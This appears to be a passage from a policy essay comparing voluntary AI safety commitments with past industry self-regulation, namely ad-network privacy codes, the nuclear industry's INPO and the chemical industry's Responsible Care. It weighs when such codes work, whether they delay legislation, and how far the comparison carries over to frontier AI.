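AI companies have more to lose from delay than advertising networks had from honouring opt-outs. A network lost part of its revenue from each user who opted out, whereas an AI company that waits three months may lose its whole lead. Outsiders can also do little when a company weakens its promise. *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity* (2026) notes that when Anthropic revised its safety framework in May 2025, in ways some observers considered weaker, no outside body could object or demand an explanation.

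Google's voluntary promise not to develop AI for weapons or surveillance lasted about seven years. Google made it in 2018, after staff protested against a military contract called Project Maven, and dropped it in early 2025, citing competition and geopolitics, according to Wildeford's *The promises and perils of voluntary commitments for AI safety*. Staff had won the promise but could not protect it. By then, Google had dismissed employees who protested against a later contract with Israel.

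AI companies also find it harder to prove good conduct, even when they want to. *Beyond Training* (2026) examines ways of checking the companies that run AI models for customers, and rates three of these methods as blocked under pure self-regulation. Each relies on an attestation, a formal statement about what a system is doing, which means little unless a trusted third party vouches for it. The paper adds that an industry could create such a body, with accredited laboratories or independent auditors, but does not count this as pure self-regulation.

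Foreign competition matters more too, because the NAI's members had no equivalent of the downloadable Chinese models.

Finally, people who distrusted advertising networks could protect themselves. Jonathan Mayer told Gizmodo in 2018 that Do Not Track had been "the polite option", and that ad blocking had taken off without it. Ad blockers limited the damage when the advertising codes failed. If AI commitments fail, people will have much less protection. A hospital can improve its defences against an AI agent that tries to break in, but the public has no equivalent of an ad blocker against a model that helps to start an epidemic.

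### Nuclear power's inspectors

Self-regulation has worked better in American nuclear power, the example its defenders usually cite. In March 1979 part of a reactor core melted at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania. That December the utilities founded the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO) to inspect one another's plants. Around 2010 INPO inspected each site every two years with a team of about twenty. A third were permanent inspectors, a third were on loan from the industry for up to two years, and the rest came from other companies' plants for that one inspection. The team spent two weeks at the plant and several more weeks preparing and writing reports.

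Ho Nieh, chair of the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), the federal regulator, says that INPO's checks are "way more intrusive than anything the NRC does" (Camacho 2026, *A critical moment for the nuclear safety policeman*). INPO relies mainly on peer pressure, but it also has stronger means of influence. A utility must be an INPO member to buy a policy from the industry's mutual insurer, which also uses INPO's inspections to set premiums. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* describes a case in which INPO got two senior executives at a plant's owner dismissed by passing damaging information to the NRC, which can revoke a plant's licence.

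The US commission on the 2010 Gulf oil spill considered whether drilling could have a body like INPO, the US nuclear industry's self-regulator. World Nuclear News' *Nuclear power a leader in safety* summarises the conditions the commission identified for INPO's success: the worst company could ruin the reputation of the rest, no company could operate without the government's permission, and the industry knew more than any regulator could. Frontier AI probably meets the first condition and clearly meets the third, but it doesn't meet the second, because an American company needs no licence to train or release a model.

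Utilities' self-interest helped too. Camacho cites Massachusetts Institute of Technology research linking INPO's work to fewer unexpected shutdowns, and INPO says recovering from even a simple emergency shutdown costs roughly $10 million. Safer plants therefore sold more electricity. Utilities also had no foreign rivals who could sell cheaper power to their customers during repairs.

Shared risk alone had not been enough to make the operators police themselves. In 1975 Congress made them insure one another against major accidents, but each would pay only after an accident, and they created no effective body to do so until after Three Mile Island. A shared reputation can also encourage secrecy. When the plant's owner sued the reactor's manufacturer, damaging details about both began to come out, and other utilities pressed them to settle.

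It is hard to say how much of the improvement INPO caused. Every utility with a nuclear plant joined, so there are no outsiders to compare with members, and public pressure and federal regulation also increased after 1979. James Ellis, then INPO's head, wrote in slides for a talk at Stanford that self-regulation was "not perfect and not sufficient."

INPO now has a problem with newcomers similar to the NAI's. Camacho found that only one of nine companies in a federal programme for new reactor designs was in INPO's scheme for suppliers. One of the others, Aalo Atomics, thought it was too early to commit before it knew how the government would oversee small reactors. Nieh has defended plans for fewer federal inspections by pointing to the industry's strong safety culture. If the regulator steps back because INPO works, it removes oversight that helped make INPO effective.

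### Responsible Care in the chemical industry

The chemical industry's programme, Responsible Care, began in Canada in 1985, the year after a gas leak killed thousands of people in Bhopal, India. The main American trade association adopted it by 1989. Jennifer Nash, in a chapter for the US National Academies, found that codes of this kind appear in industries the public considers dangerous or untrustworthy. A company could get many of the benefits, such as the association's lobbying, without joining.

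Unlike the nuclear power industry, the chemical industry had many companies outside its programme, so researchers could test its effect. King and Lenox (2000), in *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions*, compared the environmental records of members and non-members and found no sign that members improved faster. Their results favoured the prediction that companies would join for the good name and do little, over the prediction that membership would lead them to copy their better peers. They concluded that effective self-regulation is hard to maintain without explicit penalties. The association could expel members, but in practice it relied on peer pressure.

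The comparison with non-members matters because pollution was falling anyway. In The Duke Chronicle's *Fuqua study finds pollution problems* (2002), Lenox attributed the industry's improvement mainly to public pressure and more efficient production. Anyone who looked only at members would have seen pollution fall and credited the code. The same mistake is possible with INPO, and with AI companies whose models become safer for commercial reasons.

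*Policing Pollution* (Cunningham, 1994) also found collective-action problems in Responsible Care among Australian chemical companies. But by 2002 the American association had replaced the programme's older codes and added a compulsory security programme that outsiders verified. In Tuck School of Business' *The Promise and Peril of Industry Self-Regulation?*, King cites a federal report that credits the research with directly helping to improve Responsible Care. King has an interest in that conclusion, but the timing is consistent with it.

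| Condition | Ad networks | Nuclear operators | Chemical companies | Frontier AI companies |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Damage to rivals when one company fails | Small | Severe | Serious | Probably large, but untested |
| Checks inside the company | Reviews by NAI staff | Inspections by peers and the regulator | Few at first, more by 2002 | Auditors due by the end of 2026 |
| Cost of staying out | Small | No cover from the mutual insurer | Small | Small in the US, more paperwork in the EU |

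AI resembles nuclear power in the first row, but the comparison in the second row depends on audits that have not yet happened. In the third row, the American accord makes AI companies much more like the ad networks.

*When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* suggests making insurance compulsory for AI developers, preferably through a mutual insurer they jointly own. Each developer would then have to join and would have some say over the others' conduct. The paper describes the Frontier Model Forum as a possible starting point that still has "a very long way to go" before it resembles INPO.

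### Voluntary frameworks as trial versions of law

The strongest objection to the tracking comparison is that it rests on a mistaken view of what the AI commitments are for. Wildeford argues that safety rules normally begin as voluntary practice. Companies write individual policies and make joint promises, the workable parts become standard practice, and legislators then make them compulsory. The example is aviation, where airlines' own standards later became the foundation of federal rules. Wildeford adds that a voluntary practice can acquire legal force without a new law. A court deciding whether a company was negligent often looks at what similar companies do, so once most developers test models for dangerous abilities, one that doesn't is easier to sue.

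The record since 2023 supports this argument well. California made published safety frameworks compulsory two years after Anthropic wrote the first one, and New York's law and the EU's code also require them. The CSIS study found that the state bills that passed mirrored what companies already did. This is what one would expect if the companies' promises served as drafts of the law.

However, the same finding suggests that if legislators copy existing practice, companies help decide how strict the law will be. California and New York both dropped a requirement for outside evaluators, which few companies would have met already. Privacy law may have followed the same pattern. Most state privacy acts let people opt out of targeted advertising and don't require companies to ask first, which is the arrangement the networks preferred in 2000.

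Wildeford also doubts that practice can become law fast enough for AI. The aviation industry had decades to turn practice into law, and it could learn from crashes. Wildeford points out that a 1911 dam failure in Pennsylvania killed 78 people and led to the state's first dam safety law, but that nobody could learn from a disaster that killed everyone.

### Codes that delay a law

Many privacy advocates believe that voluntary codes postpone laws. Arvind Narayanan, a Princeton computer scientist who took part in the Do Not Track talks, told Gizmodo that the threat of federal legislation brought advertisers to the table around 2011. As the threat faded, he said, the long negotiations helped advertisers "to create the illusion of a voluntary self-regulatory process", which seemed to make regulation unnecessary. Linda Griffin of Mozilla, which had also taken part in the talks, applied the lesson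 to AI three weeks after the White House commitments, which she called "a handshake agreement" that companies were highly likely to break (Griffin, 2023, *How to Avoid Repeating the Self-Regulatory Fallacy with AI*).

Narayanan was well placed to observe the talks, but not to know why Congress didn't act. If the talks had been the main obstacle to a federal privacy law, one should have become more likely after they failed. Congress passed none after the DAA walked out in 2013, just as it had passed none when the NAI shrank a decade earlier. Lobbying, disagreements between the parties and disputes over state powers would probably have been enough to stop a bill even without the talks.

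A short delay can still matter if Congress is open to a law only briefly. Suppose a bill has a 15% chance of passing in each of two years of public concern and almost none afterwards. Its total chance of passing is 1 − 0.85², or about 28%. If a code halves the yearly chance to 7.5%, the total falls to about 14%. The code then prevents a law in about one case in seven, even if it later fails. This is consistent with what happened in 2012 and 2013, though nobody can measure how much the talks changed any legislator's mind.

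The AI record contradicts the simplest version of the delay argument, because two large states passed laws while the commitments were in force. Congress has not acted since the companies signed the accord, but it was already stuck by then.

The two arguments are compatible, because a promise can lead one government to delay regulation while another uses it as a draft for a law. In 2000 states had no modern privacy laws that could have incorporated the NAI's principles, so the networks' promises to the Federal Trade Commission had little effect beyond Washington. AI companies made their promises to the White House and to the governments at the Seoul summit, and California turned the idea into law without waiting for either to act.

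### Reading one case

The tracking case is good evidence of how a voluntary code can fail, because the record is detailed enough to follow individual companies. It can't show how often codes fail, since people study the NAI and Do Not Track partly because they went badly. A code that worked for twenty years attracts fewer critical reports.

Other privacy codes add less evidence than they seem to. World Privacy Forum (2011) told federal officials about several that had faded, including the Online Privacy Alliance, which began in 1998 and last reported activity in about 2001. But these groups faced the same commission, market crash and loss of political interest as the NAI, so they are not fully independent cases.

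Nuclear power and chemicals provide more independent evidence. King's review of self-regulation lists three features of the more effective programmes: pressure from regulators or campaigners, impartial checks on members, and a forum for revising the rules. INPO had the first two from early on, and Responsible Care improved after it added outside checks. The NAI of 2002 lacked all three. This agreement across industries supports the tracking lesson better than the tracking case alone does, but it comes from a handful of well-known programmes. To estimate a failure rate, researchers would need a list of codes compiled before anyone knew how they turned out.
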